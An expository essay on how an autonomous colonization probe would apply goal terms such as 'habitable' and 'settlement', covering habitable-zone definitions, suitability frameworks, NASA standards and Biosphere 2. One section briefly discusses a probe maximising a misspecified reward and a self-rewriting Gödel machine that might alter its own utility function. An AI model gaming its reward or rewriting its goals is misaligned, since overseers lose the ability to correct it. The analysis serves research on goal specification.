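# Defining "habitable" and "settlement" for places no designer has observed

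## What a colonization system has to decide without its designers

An autonomous colonization system is a spacecraft that would travel to another world and make it ready for people, or populate it, with no crew aboard and nobody on Earth in control. Nobody has built one. Engineers and novelists have described such machines for decades, mostly with other stars in mind, and most of the technical literature is about whether they are feasible. But whoever launches the machine also has to tell it what to achieve, in words such as "habitable" and "settlement". People learned to use those words in places they already knew, and the machine has to apply them somewhere else, where the definitions it was given may not match what its designers meant.

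### The Founder probe and the seedship

*Artificial Intelligence for Interstellar Travel* (Hein and Baxter, 2018) sorts AI probes into four types. An Explorer carries out a science programme that people fixed before launch, in a star system whose properties they already know. A Philosopher devises its own programme on arrival. An Ambassador handles contact with extraterrestrial intelligence. A Founder colonizes, using local materials on a large scale to build a habitat ready for humans and, in the most ambitious versions, altering a whole planet (terraforming). It has to find resources, design structures, process materials, build, and test what it has built. Hein and Baxter leave a good deal to the machine, including whether the colonies float in space or stand on a surface, which in their mission sequence depends on "the judgment of the probe's AI".

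The colonists could follow in a crewed "world ship", but this would be enormously expensive. A seedship would be cheaper because it carries embryos or genetic data instead of adults. Crowl, Hunt and Hein (2012), in *Embryo Space Colonisation to Overcome the Interstellar Time Distance Bottleneck*, base their case for seedships on speed. A scientific mission is usually expected to end within the career of a scientist who works on it, so it must travel fast, which creates problems with propulsion, vehicle mass, impacts and braking. A mission meant to found a surviving colony has no such deadline, so frozen embryos could travel slowly, perhaps on near-term solar sails, once ectogenesis (growing a foetus outside the body) has matured. Edwards (2021), in *Android Noahs and embryo Arks*, reviewed the state of these embryo strategies and considered using the same method to repopulate Earth after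 a catastrophe.

At a minimum, the ship's AI would have to build the habitat and raise the first generation to adulthood without any adult humans. Crowl and his co-authors thought that androids running a well-programmed expert system could serve as parents. Hein and Baxter think this may be optimistic. Children get much more than care from the society around them, including language, culture and possibly some of the microbes a human body needs. Nobody yet knows the minimum a surrogate would have to supply.

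A colonization system has to make these decisions itself because of its distance from Earth. When a present-day probe meets something new, it stops and waits for mission control to work out what to do. A Mars rover halts or backs away from an unexpected obstacle, and a spacecraft with a navigation fault puts itself into a "safe" mode. Hein and Baxter point out that this won't work at Alpha Centauri, because a signal takes years each way. Even Voyager 1, which reached one light-day from Earth in November 2026, needs only two days for a reply, as IBTimes UK's *NASA's Voyager 1 Hits Historic One Light-Day Milestone* explains. An orbiting probe might be able to wait years for instructions, but a nursery full of children could not.

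### How much spacecraft decide today

The most advanced case so far is a pair of drives that NASA's Perseverance rover made on Mars on 8 and 10 December 2025, covering 210 and 246 metres. NASA calls them the first drives on another world planned by artificial intelligence. *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026), from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which runs the rover, describes how a team used Anthropic's Claude models to study orbital images and slope data, identify boulder fields and sand ripples, and lay a path of waypoints between them. This planning took place on Earth rather than on the rover, and engineers ran the commands through a virtual replica of the rover, checking more than 500,000 variables, before sending them to Mars.

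The rover makes some decisions itself. People set its destination, and its auto-navigation re-plans the path around obstacles. Since February 2026 it can also find its own position to within about 25 centimetres in about two minutes, according to NASA. Before that, it had to get its position from Earth, which took a day or more according to JPL's *Perseverance Pinpoints Its Location at Mala Mala*.

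Three small rovers are due to test a looser kind of order on the Moon. They will receive a single instruction, to work out among themselves how to explore a patch of ground, and will elect a leader and assign their own tasks (Kanjumba, 2026). JPL's project page, *CADRE*, describes them as "largely autonomous". They have not flown yet. In November 2026, NASA's schedule listed their lander for early 2027 (Jspace News, *Intuitive Machines revenue rises to $269 million in Q3*, 2026).

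These machines choose how to reach a goal that people have set in terms instruments can check. For example, a rover has reached a waypoint when its position matches the coordinates. The closest thing to an exception is software that lets rovers pick out "interesting" rock formations and act on the choice. If the software misapplies that word, the rover misses an observation, and scientists on Earth can look at the pictures afterwards and correct the software.

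### The order, and the terms for discussing it

Suppose, then, that engineers send out a Founder probe with the order "establish a settlement at a habitable site".

The order states a goal, which is a description of an outcome that the system acts to bring about. Its goal terms are "habitable" and "settlement", the words that must be applied to decide whether the probe has met the goal. A utility function expresses a goal in numbers. It assigns a value to every possible course of events, with higher values for those the designers prefer, and the system chooses the actions with the highest expected value. The crudest utility function for this order would assign 1 if a settlement comes to exist at a habitable site and 0 if none does.

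The probe needs a success criterion, which is a test it can run to determine whether it has succeeded. An example is "Two hundred residents, fed from local produce for ten years." This test assumes a world that contains residents, produce and years. An agent's ontology is the set of objects, states and variables it uses to model the world. If the agent replaces its ontology with a better one, its goal may be defined in terms that the new ontology lacks. This problem is called an ontological crisis.

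The last term, "extension", comes from the philosophy of language and means the set of things to which a word correctly applies. If there are habitable places around other stars, they already belong to the extension of "habitable", though nobody has seen them. A success criterion also defines a set, which contains everything that passes the test. Designers can compare the two sets over the places they know, but beyond those places they have to trust that the sets still match.

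*Artificial Intelligence Probes for Interstellar Exploration and Colonization* (Hein, 2016) recounts an old objection to symbolic AI, known as symbol grounding, that when nothing connects a system's symbols to reality, their meaning depends on an outside human interpreter. Instruments supply some of the missing connection. A barometer, for example, ties the symbol "pressure" to the air outside the hull. No instrument does that for "settlement", and no human is aboard to interpret it.

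### Three ways for a goal term to fail

Sometimes the definition of "habitable" doesn't settle whether a planet qualifies. Suppose the criteria include a daily mean temperature between 5 and 30 °C, and the probe arrives at a planet that always keeps the same face to its star. The star never rises or sets anywhere on the surface, so there is no day to average over. An engineer would probably average over twenty-four hours, but that requires a new decision about what the criterion was for, which the probe would have to make itself.

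A definite but wrong verdict is more dangerous. A criterion might list ranges for temperature, pressure, radiation and water, and a sterile planet could fall within all of them. Hein and Baxter count a human-compatible biome, the micro-organisms that people live among, as vital for survival, and on a sterile planet the probe would have to engineer one. Nobody on Earth lives without microbes, so a designer who drew up the list from familiar places could easily leave them out. The probe would then measure the planet accurately, apply the criterion as written, and start growing embryos without the biome they would need to survive.

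The remaining failure involves words that people could test in several ways, where every test gave the same result on Earth. A settlement on Earth is both a built place with homes, water and power and a community of people who live there. Except in ghost towns, the two go together, so anyone drafting the order would have had no reason to choose between them. But a Founder probe finishes the homes before any colonists exist. Both meanings fit everything the designers ever called a settlement, yet under the first the mission is over and the embryos can stay frozen, while under the second the hard part has not begun.

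Whether a probe can detect that its definition of "habitable" or "settlement" has failed depends on how the definition failed. If the test can't run, the probe can detect that it has no verdict. If different readings of the word would give different verdicts, the probe can detect this only if it stores more than one reading and compares the results. If the verdict is wrong, the probe gets no sign of the error, because the result looks the same as a correct one.

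### What Hein and Baxter's framework measures

Hein and Baxter also treat the probe's situation mathematically, using a measure called pragmatic general intelligence. Goertzel (2010) defined it in *Toward a Formal Characterization of Real-World General Intelligence* as an agent's capability to achieve goals in environments, relative to prior distributions over those goals and environments.

The measure starts from an interaction sequence, the running record of what an agent $\pi$ has done, observed and received as reward. Each goal $g$ comes with a function $r_g$ that maps every finite sequence of this kind to a "raw reward" between 0 and 1. The expected total of these rewards in an environment $\mu$ over a time span $T$, which the framework caps at 1, is the agent's expected goal achievement, $V^{\pi}_{\mu,g,T}$. The overall score adds up these values, each with a weight $\nu(\mu)$ for the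 environment and a weight $\gamma(g,\mu)$ for the goal in that environment:

$$\Pi(\pi)=\sum_{\mu,\,g,\,T}\nu(\mu)\,\gamma(g,\mu)\,V^{\pi}_{\mu,g,T}$$

Breadth and depth trade off in this sum. Without the weights, an agent that expects 0.2 on each of two goals scores 0.4, the same as an agent that expects 0.4 on one goal.

Their equation 5 applies the score to the simplest probe, the Explorer, whose software learned from a fixed body of data before launch. Write $\nu_{solsys}$ for the distribution of environments found in the solar system, and let $sim$ be a similarity function that equals 1 when two distributions are identical and less than 1 when they differ. Then

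$$\lim_{sim(\nu,\,\nu_{solsys})\to 0}\Pi(\pi_{explorer})=0$$

As the environments the probe may meet become less like the solar system, the sum gives more weight to those where the Explorer gets almost no reward, so its score falls towards zero. This result depends on Hein and Baxter's assumption that reward is close to zero in any environment far enough outside the solar-system distribution, so the equation mostly restates that assumption. They also give no formula for $sim$, so it is unclear how different an environment must be for reward to fall that low. The equation is still a reasonable description of software that fails outside its training data. Hein and Baxter add that giving the probe a workshop would not change the result, because extra tools do not remove the limits of the training data.

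The equation does not cover the Founder. For the Philosopher, Hein and Baxter propose a Gödel machine, a program that rewrites its own code whenever it can prove that the rewrite will earn more reward. They conclude that its score is at least the Explorer's, and that the Founder's is at least the Philosopher's if both face the same environments and goals. Far from home the Explorer's score is zero, so the inequalities guarantee only that the Founder's score there is zero or better. But we can still accept the hope behind them and suppose that a Founder can earn high reward anywhere.

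The system would still be exposed to all three failures, because the framework's $r_g$ returns a number for every finite interaction sequence. This includes sequences on the planet with no days, so either a person or a default in the code has already determined whether that planet counts as habitable. On the sterile planet, the function returns a value close to 1, which raises the probe's score. For the finished town with nobody in it, there are two candidate functions, $r_1$ for the built place and $r_2$ for the community. They give the same values for the histories the designers considered, but different values for this one. The framework can compute a score with either function, but it has no term that specifies which one the designers meant.

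So equation 5 describes a loss of competence, in which the probe can no longer earn its reward. If the reward stops matching what the designers wanted, the change does not show up in $\Pi$, and the probe may still score very high. The Gödel machine does not prevent this, because its proofs are about the reward as written. It could in principle also rewrite the utility function, and how anyone would then keep it from harmful actions is a question Hein and Baxter list as open.

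The framework might be extended to cover meaning by spreading the goal weights $\gamma(g,\mu)$, which can vary with the environment, over several readings of "settlement". The score would then reflect how well the probe does across those readings. This would be better than assigning 0.5 to any history that the goal term leaves unclear, which would give an undecided case the same score as a half-built colony. Somebody would still have to supply the weights, and so judge in advance how plausible each reading will be in a place nobody has seen. Hein and Baxter wanted to rank probes by capability, and for that purpose it is sensible to hold the goal function fixed.

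It does limit what testing can achieve. Hein and Baxter call tests before launch mandatory and expect to run them in the solar system and in simulations. These tests would expose a probe that cannot mine, build or repair, but they would not distinguish $r_1$ from $r_2$ on any site where the homes and the residents arrive together. A simulated planet could distinguish them if its programmer included an empty town.

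## How "habitable" has been defined

Most of the work on defining "habitable" comes from astronomers. They know of thousands of planets around other stars but have little telescope time, so they need a way to choose which to study first. Their simplest definition depends only on a planet's distance from its star. Other definitions add requirements about the planet's surface, its resemblance to Earth or, most recently, the needs of one particular organism.

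### The habitable zone

The habitable zone is the range of distances from a star at which an Earth-like planet could keep liquid water on its surface. *Carbonate-silicate cycle predictions of Earth-like planetary climates* traces the beginnings of the idea to Newton, who remarked in 1687 that Earth's water would vaporize at Mercury's orbit and freeze at Saturn's. The modern version goes back to the climate model in *Habitable zones around main sequence stars* (Kasting, Whitmire and Reynolds, 1993).

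"Habitable Zones around Main Sequence Stars" (Kasting, Whitmire and Reynolds, 1993) estimates how close to the Sun and how far from it a planet with an atmosphere of carbon dioxide, water vapour and nitrogen could orbit and still have liquid water on its surface. The limits are 0.95 and 1.37 astronomical units (AU), where 1 AU is the distance between Earth and the Sun. Closer in, water vapour rises high enough for sunlight to split it, the hydrogen escapes to space, and the planet gradually loses its oceans. Farther out, carbon dioxide condenses into clouds, which in the paper's model cool the surface by reflecting sunlight. Between the limits, a feedback steadies the climate. Volcanoes release carbon dioxide and the weathering of rocks removes it, but weathering almost stops on a frozen planet, so the gas builds up and warms the planet again.

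Kopparapu, Ramirez and colleagues (2013), in *Habitable Zones Around Main-Sequence Stars*, redid the calculation with newer data on how water vapour and carbon dioxide absorb radiation, and got 0.99 to 1.70 AU. They fixed the surface temperature and computed how much sunlight would maintain it. The outer limit moved so far mainly because other researchers had found that carbon dioxide clouds generally warm a planet. Kopparapu and colleagues therefore dropped the cloud limit and used the "maximum greenhouse" limit, beyond which extra carbon dioxide cools a planet more by scattering sunlight than it warms it by trapping heat. The 1993 model had put that limit at 1.67 AU.

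Mars orbits at about 1.52 AU, so this correction put it inside the estimated zone. Neither Mars nor the definition had changed, so the extension of "habitable zone" was the same as before. Astronomers had changed the success criterion they used for it. A probe launched with the 1.37 AU limit in its memory would have rejected Mars's orbit, while one launched twenty years later would have accepted it.

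The inner limit has moved less, but Earth is close to it. According to *Inner Edge Habitable Zone Limits Around Main Sequence Stars* (2024), the 1993 model put the limit at 10% more sunlight than Earth receives today, and the 2013 model put it at only 1.4% more. The 2013 model left out the warming and cooling effects of clouds, and Kopparapu and colleagues expected the true zone to extend further in both directions. A more recent figure for the inner limit is 0.97 AU.

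All these numbers assume a planet like Earth. Hydrogen or methane in the air could keep a planet warm farther from its star, and a planet with no air can orbit anywhere in the zone and have no liquid water on its surface. Tasker, Tan and colleagues (2017) point out in *The language of exoplanet ranking metrics needs to change* that the Moon is in the Sun's habitable zone too.

### Liquid water on the surface

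If a climate model or an instrument can supply surface temperatures, "habitable" can be defined by temperature instead of distance from the star. The most common measure of this kind is the liquid-water index, the fraction of a planet's surface with a temperature between the freezing and boiling points of water. A planet with 30% of its surface in that range scores 0.3. *Assessing the Climate and Habitability of Tidally Locked Rocky Exoplanets* (2026) covers the index for planets that always keep the same face to their star. The index works on these planets even though they have no day-night cycle, because it measures area.

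The boiling point of water is a generous upper limit. Silva and colleagues proposed a variant with an upper limit of 50 °C, just below the temperature at which most proteins and nucleic acids denature. They were looking for planets where life could stay active long enough to change the atmosphere in ways telescopes could detect, so their limit depends on the purpose of the search as well as on biology.

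Neither index accounts for water. Woodward and colleagues added rainfall in 2025, and *Maximum Lifetime of the Vegetative Biosphere* (2026) applies their measure to simulated climates. A region keeps its temperature-based rating only if rainfall at least matches evaporation and reaches 250 mm a year. Otherwise it is rated "limited". Cairo gets about 25 mm of rain a year and would be "limited", although millions of people live there on water from the Nile. Woodward and colleagues anticipated such cases and intended the ratings to describe a region's predominant life, without ruling out other kinds. A probe that read "limited" as "unsuitable" would be using the rating in a way they did not intend.

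### How official reports use the word

Space agencies plan decades of work around the search for habitable planets. In *A Terminology and Quantitative Framework for Assessing the Habitability*, Apai, Barnes and colleagues (2025) checked whether seven of the agencies' planning documents define "habitable". Their working group in NExSS, NASA's research network on exoplanets, spent three years on the problem.

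| Report | What counts as habitable |
|---|---|
| Exoplanet Task Force (2008) | Liquid water present on the surface |
| US National Academies, exoplanet strategy (2018) | Large-scale surface conditions that a telescope could detect, with the habitable zone as a guide |
| US National Academies, astrobiology strategy (2019) | "an environment's ability, or inability, to support life" |
| LUVOIR telescope proposal (2019) | For a "candidate", surface water is possible; for confirmation, surface water and other Earth-like properties |
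| HabEx telescope proposal (2020) | No definition; in practice, water vapour in the atmosphere |
| US astronomy decadal survey (2021) | No definition in the main text; in practice, a rocky planet in the habitable zone |
| ESA, Voyage 2050 (2021) | Prerequisites are liquid water, energy, complex chemistry and relative stability |

The decadal survey uses "habitable planet" and similar phrases more than 150 times and makes the search for such planets a central theme of the decade. The LUVOIR proposal changes its usage partway through. It calls its second phase of observations a "habitable planet characterization program", although a planet only needs to be in the habitable zone and show water vapour to be included in that phase.

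A probe's verdict would depend on which of these definitions it used. Jupiter's moon Europa probably has an ocean under its ice. It has no liquid water on its surface and is far outside the habitable zone, so it fails the 2008 test and the decadal survey's, but it might well pass the astrobiology strategy's. A rocky planet with some water vapour in its air and no liquid water anywhere would pass HabEx's test and fail LUVOIR's final one. Astronomers can tolerate these differences because they read the reports knowing what each telescope can detect, but a probe would have only the word "habitable" to go on.

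### Similarity to Earth

Another approach gives each planet a score for how closely it resembles Earth. Schulze-Makuch and colleagues introduced the Earth Similarity Index in 2011. It uses radius, density, escape velocity (the speed needed to leave the planet) and surface temperature. *Statistical-likelihood Exo-Planetary Habitability Index (SEPHI)* (2017) describes it as a product of relative differences, which in its usual form is

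$$\mathrm{ESI}=\prod_{i=1}^{4}\left(1-\frac{|x_i-x_{i\oplus}|}{x_i+x_{i\oplus}}\right)^{w_i/4}$$

Here $x_i$ is the planet's value for quantity $i$, $x_{i\oplus}$ is Earth's value, and $w_i$ is a weight. A copy of Earth scores 1. The index is still in use. *Habitability Study of Terrestrial Planets* (2026) cites the thresholds of the Planetary Habitability Laboratory in Puerto Rico, which calls a planet Earth-like at a score of 0.8 and, "optimistically", potentially habitable at 0.73.

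Tasker and her co-authors object to treating such a ranking as a measure of habitability. For most exoplanets, astronomers have only two independent measurements, the starlight the planet receives and either its radius or its minimum mass, and they have to infer everything else. They can use the starlight to calculate an equilibrium temperature, which ignores the warming effect of the atmosphere. This temperature is 255 K for Earth and about 300 K for Venus, so the temperature factor in the formula, which compares Venus with Earth, is 0.92 before weighting. Using the actual surface temperatures, 288 K and 735 K, would lower it to 0.56. No spacecraft has lasted much more than two hours on the surface of Venus, but an astronomer near another star who knew only the two planets' sizes and equilibrium temperatures would give Venus an index of 0.9, well into the Earth-like range.

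Tasker and colleagues accept that rankings are needed to decide where to point telescopes, but they want names that show what the rankings measure, such as "Temperate Zone" for the habitable zone. The word "temperate" has gained some acceptance. Voyage 2050 uses it for its top exoplanet theme, and *Predictive Rankings of the Probability for Temperate Terrestrial Worlds* (2026) uses it in ranking target stars for NASA's Habitable Worlds Observatory.

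A probe in orbit could answer part of this objection by measuring the surface temperature. But there would still be only one planet that everyone agrees is habitable, and a single example cannot show which departures from it matter. *Multivariate Statistical Analysis of Exoplanet Habitability* (2025) tries five sets of thresholds, from within 10% of Earth's values to a "very relaxed" set that accepts radii up to three times Earth's and equilibrium temperatures from 130 to 400 K. Earth passes the strictest set by construction, and the paper deliberately chose the relaxed limits to include it, so Earth can't help anyone choose between the sets.

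*Quantifying the Classification of Exoplanets* (2021) defends the Earth-centred approach by arguing that Earth's is the only habitability we know, so a search has to begin with planets like it. That seems right for a search, because a later survey can still find a strange but habitable planet that the index missed. But a colonization probe that relies on a high score may not get another attempt if the score is wrong.

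### Habitable for which organism?

Biologists, chemists and astronomers have no definition of life that they all accept, and Apai and colleagues think this is a deeper cause of the disagreement over "habitable" than poor data. A habitable place is one that meets the requirements of life, so they conclude that no definition of habitability can apply universally without an accepted definition of life. In Steward Observatory's *Astrobiologists Still Need A Viable Definition Of Life* (2025), Apai called this the biggest challenge in the project.

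Philosophers disagree about whether there will ever be an agreed definition of life. Carol Cleland compares the problem to defining water before anyone knew about molecules. People could list water's properties, but they could not say what it was until chemistry had advanced. On this view, a definition of life may come, but it is premature to look for one now. Edouard Machery thinks "life" is a folk concept that seems clear only until somebody examines it. He expects scientists in different fields to go on defining it in incompatible ways because they study different things.

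One response is to look for physical requirements general enough to cover any life. *Quantitative Nonequilibrium Pathway from Fundamental Physics to the Emergence and Persistence* (2026) proposes a set of measurable margins that are meant to work for solvents other than water. They include the power available compared with the power needed for maintenance and growth, how accurately genetic molecules copy themselves, how well the chemistry stays in one place, and how stable the climate is. By its rough estimate, present-day Earth has two to four times the power that life needs. A strength of the proposal is that experiments could refute it. But it still assumes that living things copy information, which is part of a definition of life, so it only partly avoids having to define life.

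A colonization system can avoid much of this trouble because its designers know which species they are sending. They need a definition of "habitable for humans" rather than one for life in general, and Apai and colleagues allow for definitions of that form.

### Matching a habitat to an organism

One framework replaces "habitable" with "suitable habitat for X", where X can be a single cell, a species or a whole ecosystem. The framework uses the term "metabolism" for any of these. An assessment then compares a model of the place with a model of what X needs.

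The model of the place begins with a list of variables, such as temperature and pressure. One complete set of values, written $x$, is the habitat's state. Nobody knows the state exactly, so the model gives a probability distribution over the possible states, $H(x)$, built from measurements of this planet and from general knowledge of similar ones. The model of the organism is a viability function, $V(x)$, which gives the probability that X can sustain itself if the state is $x$. Suitability is the average of $V$ over all the possible states, each weighted by its probability:

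$$Q=\int V(x)\,H(x)\,dx$$

In practice a computer draws many possible planets from $H$, applies $V$ to each, and reports the fraction that are viable.

The old liquid-water definition fits into this scheme as a crude viability function. It equals 1 if the temperature is between 273 and 373 K and the pressure is above 0.006 bar, and 0 otherwise. Apai and colleagues call this a simplification. The rule checks temperature and pressure separately, so it misses conditions that depend on both, such as whether water boils. Water boils at a lower temperature when the pressure is lower, so a surface at 350 K and 0.01 bar passes both checks, but any water there would boil away. Apai and colleagues' formula for vapour pressure gives a minimum of about 0.4 bar for liquid water at 350 K.

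The habitable temperature range used for archaea, single-celled organisms that include many of the hardiest known, is 257 to 395 K. The lower limit comes from microbes that kept producing methane in permafrost at −16.5 °C, and the upper limit from strains that grow at 121 and 122 °C around deep-sea vents, where the pressure keeps water from boiling. The range for cyanobacteria, the microbes that first released oxygen by photosynthesis, is only 273 to 343 K.

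Suppose a probe's instruments leave four possible surface temperatures, with the probabilities in the top row, and suppose that pressure is not a problem. The same evidence gives three different answers:

| Viability function | 260 K (0.2) | 300 K (0.4) | 350 K (0.3) | 380 K (0.1) | Suitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liquid water | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Archaea | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Cyanobacteria | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |

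Apai and colleagues try the framework on four problems. In one, astronomers have found oxygen on two hypothetical planets modelled loosely on TRAPPIST-1e and TRAPPIST-1f, which orbit a small, cool star. Both model planets are likely to allow liquid water, so under the usual definition oxygen would be an equally promising sign of photosynthesis on either. But with the function for cyanobacteria, suitability is 13% for the first planet and about 80% for the second. The first is some 90 K warmer, and probably too hot for any known organism that makes oxygen by photosynthesis.

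The percentages should not carry much weight. Apai and colleagues assumed atmospheres for the planets, because nobody knows what atmospheres the real ones have, if any. The simple greenhouse formula they print for an earlier example with the same two planets cannot produce a surface this hot. With no reflected sunlight and the strongest greenhouse effect the formula allows, the first planet reaches only about 297 K. The published result therefore seems to depend on a stronger greenhouse effect. This doesn't affect the argument about cyanobacteria, but it shows that $Q$ is no more reliable than $H$, however carefully someone has written $V$.

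### Why ruling out is easier than ruling in

The American reports in the table above all propose finding habitable planets by elimination, starting with many planets, checking one criterion after another, and dropping those that do badly. The method is sound, but Apai and colleagues explain why it can't be run in reverse.

Suppose a place is habitable if it meets all of $n$ criteria, $C_1$ to $C_n$. Given the data $D$, the probability of that is

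$$P(C_1,\dots,C_n\mid D)=P(C_1\mid D)\,P(C_2\mid C_1,D)\cdots P(C_n\mid C_1,\dots,C_{n-1},D)$$

A planet can't be more likely to meet all the criteria for habitability than to meet any one of them. If people need a solid surface and a planet has only a 2% chance of having one, it has at most a 2% chance of being habitable for them. This limit holds even if the other criteria, and how many there are, are unknown.

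Suppose the designers listed six criteria, and the probe finds that each has a 0.95 chance of being met. If the criteria are independent, the chance of meeting all six is $0.95^6$, or about 0.74. Any further requirement can only lower that figure. If the designers left out a seventh condition with a 0.1 chance of being met, the probe would still report 0.74, but the true chance would be about 0.07.

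Apai and colleagues write the formula as a plain product of separate probabilities, which is correct only if the criteria are independent given the data. Otherwise, each probability must be conditional on the earlier criteria being met, as in the version above. Real criteria are often related. For example, a planet with suitable temperature and pressure is more likely to have liquid water. Depending on how the six criteria overlap, the chance of meeting them all could be anywhere from 0.70 to 0.95. Elimination does not require independence, because the unlisted condition limits the total to 0.1 or less however the criteria are related.

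The same reasoning applies to the viability functions. The archaea function covers only temperature and pressure, so it equals 1 at 300 K even if the planet has no food for archaea. If a function includes only some of the necessary conditions and the rest are treated as met, $Q$ is an upper limit on suitability. A modeller could instead set $V$ below 1 to allow for missing variables, but would have to guess how much they matter.

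For telescope planning, an upper limit is usually enough, because the aim is to avoid wasting time on poor targets. A Founder probe can choose which sites to inspect by elimination, but before it starts raising children it needs a lower limit on the chance of survival. Apai and colleagues say this would require a complete understanding of the place and very complete data. They allow an exception for evidence that the place is already inhabited, but native microbes would show only that the planet suits those microbes.

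### What the function would need for people

Apai and colleagues say the framework could assess "a specific human", but they don't supply a function for one. Their functions cover microbes, and when they discuss more complex organisms, they leave out mammals and birds, which regulate their own body temperature. The closest existing source for a human version is NASA-STD-3001, NASA's human-system standard for spaceflight. NASA approved the latest revision of its second volume, which covers habitability and environmental health, on 14 July 2026.

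Defining breathable air alone takes several variables. NASA's *Environmental Control & Life Support System (ECLSS)* (2023) lists requirements for an inert gas to dilute the oxygen, a range for the partial pressure of oxygen, a range of total pressure that crews can tolerate indefinitely, and limits on contamination. NASA's *Habitable Atmosphere* (2023) explains that the partial pressure of a gas is the part of the total pressure that the gas contributes. A percentage can't replace it. In air that is 21% oxygen, the partial pressure of oxygen is about 160 mmHg at sea level. At a third of sea-level pressure, roughly the pressure on the summit of Everest, it is only 53 mmHg, and most people would soon lose consciousness. A human viability function therefore has to treat some variables jointly, as the liquid-water rule should have done with temperature and pressure.

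A planet at the outer edge of what astronomers call the habitable zone could have open water but enough carbon dioxide in its air to kill an unprotected person. For that outer edge, Kopparapu and colleagues considered atmospheres with between 1 and 37.8 bar of carbon dioxide. Even 1 bar is 250 times the limit in NASA's *Carbon Dioxide* (2023), which is an average of 3 mmHg over any hour. That limit was lowered from an earlier range of 3.8 to 7.5 mmHg after evidence from spaceflight and research. *A Complex Life Habitable Zone Based On Lipid Solubility Theory* argues more broadly that much of the classical habitable zone has conditions hostile to Earth-like animals and plants.

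The definition would also have to include temperature, humidity, water, noise, radiation and acceleration, since NASA treats all of these as conditions to monitor. It would have to include time too, because NASA sets limits for each airborne chemical by length of exposure. In 1996, NASA limited the solvent 2-butanone to 50 parts per million for short emergencies and 10 for stays of 7, 30 and 180 days, but set no limit for 1,000 days, according to *Revisions to Spacecraft Maximum Allowable Concentrations for 2-Butanone* (2025). A child born in a settlement would have lived there for 1,000 days before turning three.

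This mismatch affects the whole standard. NASA wrote it to keep crews safe and able to work, and NASA programmes adapt its requirements to their own missions. In the framework, viability means that an organism can complete its life cycle and maintain a stable population, but nobody has yet been born, grown up and had children on a space mission. A probe could use a function based on NASA's limits to assess fairly well whether trained adults would be safe for months. The function would be much less useful for assessing pregnancy or childhood, which are where a seedship has to begin.

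The designers would also have to decide which place $x$ describes. NASA's carbon dioxide limit applies to a "habitable volume", the sealed space where the crew lives, whereas astronomers use "habitable" to describe the open surface of a planet. A Founder probe builds sealed spaces, so $x$ could describe the air inside a finished dome. In that case, even a site on the Moon could count as habitable for as long as the machinery worked, and $H$ would have to include the chance of breakdowns. People would also share the dome with crops and microbes. For several species living together, Apai and colleagues use the conditions that all of them can tolerate, so each crop and each necessary microbe could narrow the range further.

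Apai and colleagues acknowledge limits to their framework. Its results depend on the models used, so they ask users to publish the exact version of each model with their results. The functions they supply are based on the ranges in which known organisms live, and a function for anything biochemically different would need a theory that does not exist yet. $V$ gives the chance that a population can survive, but not how large it could become, so a site that could feed twelve people might score as well as one that could feed a million. Their examples also treat each habitat as unchanging. A probe could repeat the calculation for future dates, as they did for about 500 depths below the surface of Mars, but only if its habitat model included future changes, among them those the settlers would make.

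## Habitability and life criteria that failed in use

Nobody has applied a definition of "habitable" on a planet around another star, but people have used similar criteria in a sealed greenhouse, on a space station and on Mars. Four of these criteria gave wrong or disputed results, or needed repeated correction. Each is well known because somebody noticed and recorded a problem, so the four can't show how often such criteria fail, but they do show some of the ways in which competent people with good instruments have been misled.

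### The missing oxygen in Biosphere 2

Biosphere 2 is a glass and steel structure covering 1.27 hectares in Arizona, with a rainforest, a small ocean, farmland and living quarters inside. On 26 September 1991, eight people went in for two years, intending to eat what they could grow and breathe air renewed by the plants.

The company that built Biosphere 2 defined a biosphere as "an evolving, stable, complex, self-regulating system" with several ecosystems and all five kingdoms of life. It had to support humans and their technology, and be closed to matter but open to energy and information. According to Nelson, Burgess and colleagues (1993), in *Using a Closed Ecological System to Study Earth's Biosphere*, the requirements for the living, mechanical and monitoring systems all followed from this written definition. The company also ran trials in a 480-cubic-metre test module, where people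 stayed for up to 21 days.

Trials and modelling led the designers to expect wide swings in carbon dioxide, because the building held little air compared with its soil and plants. They installed a chemical scrubber to remove some of it in the dark winter months. Carbon dioxide did swing, averaging 2,466 parts per million (ppm) in December 1991 and 1,060 ppm the following June, but nobody had expected the change in oxygen.

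Oxygen in Biosphere 2 fell from 20.9% of the air to about 14.4% in some 475 days (Dempster, 2008, *Tightly closed ecological systems reveal atmospheric subtleties*). At the site's altitude that is a partial pressure of about 95 mmHg, roughly what a climber gets at 4,100 metres. The crew had headaches and fatigue, and their physician could no longer complete a simple mathematical task (Earth Magazine, *Crew sealed inside Biosphere 2*). In January 1993, on medical advice, the managers began pumping in pure oxygen to raise the level to 19%.

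In *The Legacy of Biosphere 2 for the Study of Biospherics*, Allen, Nelson and Alling (2003) present the low oxygen in Biosphere 2 as having led to a discovery that people can stay healthy and productive with less oxygen, which could make space habitats cheaper. They helped create the project, and their claim is hard to reconcile with the crew doctor's inability to do simple arithmetic when oxygen was low.

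Part of the cause was that soil microbes used more oxygen than the plants produced. But respiration produces about one molecule of carbon dioxide for each molecule of oxygen it consumes, so a loss of 6.5 percentage points of oxygen should have added about 65,000 ppm of carbon dioxide, and the air never held more than a few thousand ppm.

Writing from inside the building, Taber MacCallum (1993) reported in *Biosphere 2 Oxygen and other Questions* that about 12,000 kg of oxygen had disappeared and that the scrubber could account for only a fifth of it. "We had no idea that the oxygen phenomena would occur," he wrote. One theory was that iron or some other substance in the soil was, in effect, rusting, and another was that carbon dioxide was turning into limestone in the soil.

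The geochemist Jeff Severinghaus and his colleagues published the answer in 1994. Concrete contains calcium hydroxide, which reacts with carbon dioxide:

$$\mathrm{Ca(OH)_2+CO_2\rightarrow CaCO_3+H_2O}$$

Concrete cores from inside the building had a carbonated layer about 2 cm thick, compared with 0.2 cm for concrete outside. The walls had been absorbing carbon dioxide, along with the oxygen in it, before the plants could recycle it. This also kept carbon dioxide low enough for the crew to tolerate, which removed the most obvious sign that respiration was exceeding photosynthesis.

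#### Why earlier tests had not shown it

Closed habitats had existed before. In the Soviet Bios-3 experiments, crews of two or three lived in a sealed facility for up to six months. But these earlier systems leaked between 1% and 10% of their air a day, and Biosphere 2 leaked less than 10% a year. Dempster uses a simple equation to show why this matters. If $C$ is the oxygen concentration inside, $C_a$ the concentration outside, $r$ the fraction of the air exchanged each day, and $f(t)$ the change due to processes inside, then

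$$\frac{dC}{dt}=(C_a-C)\,r+f(t)$$

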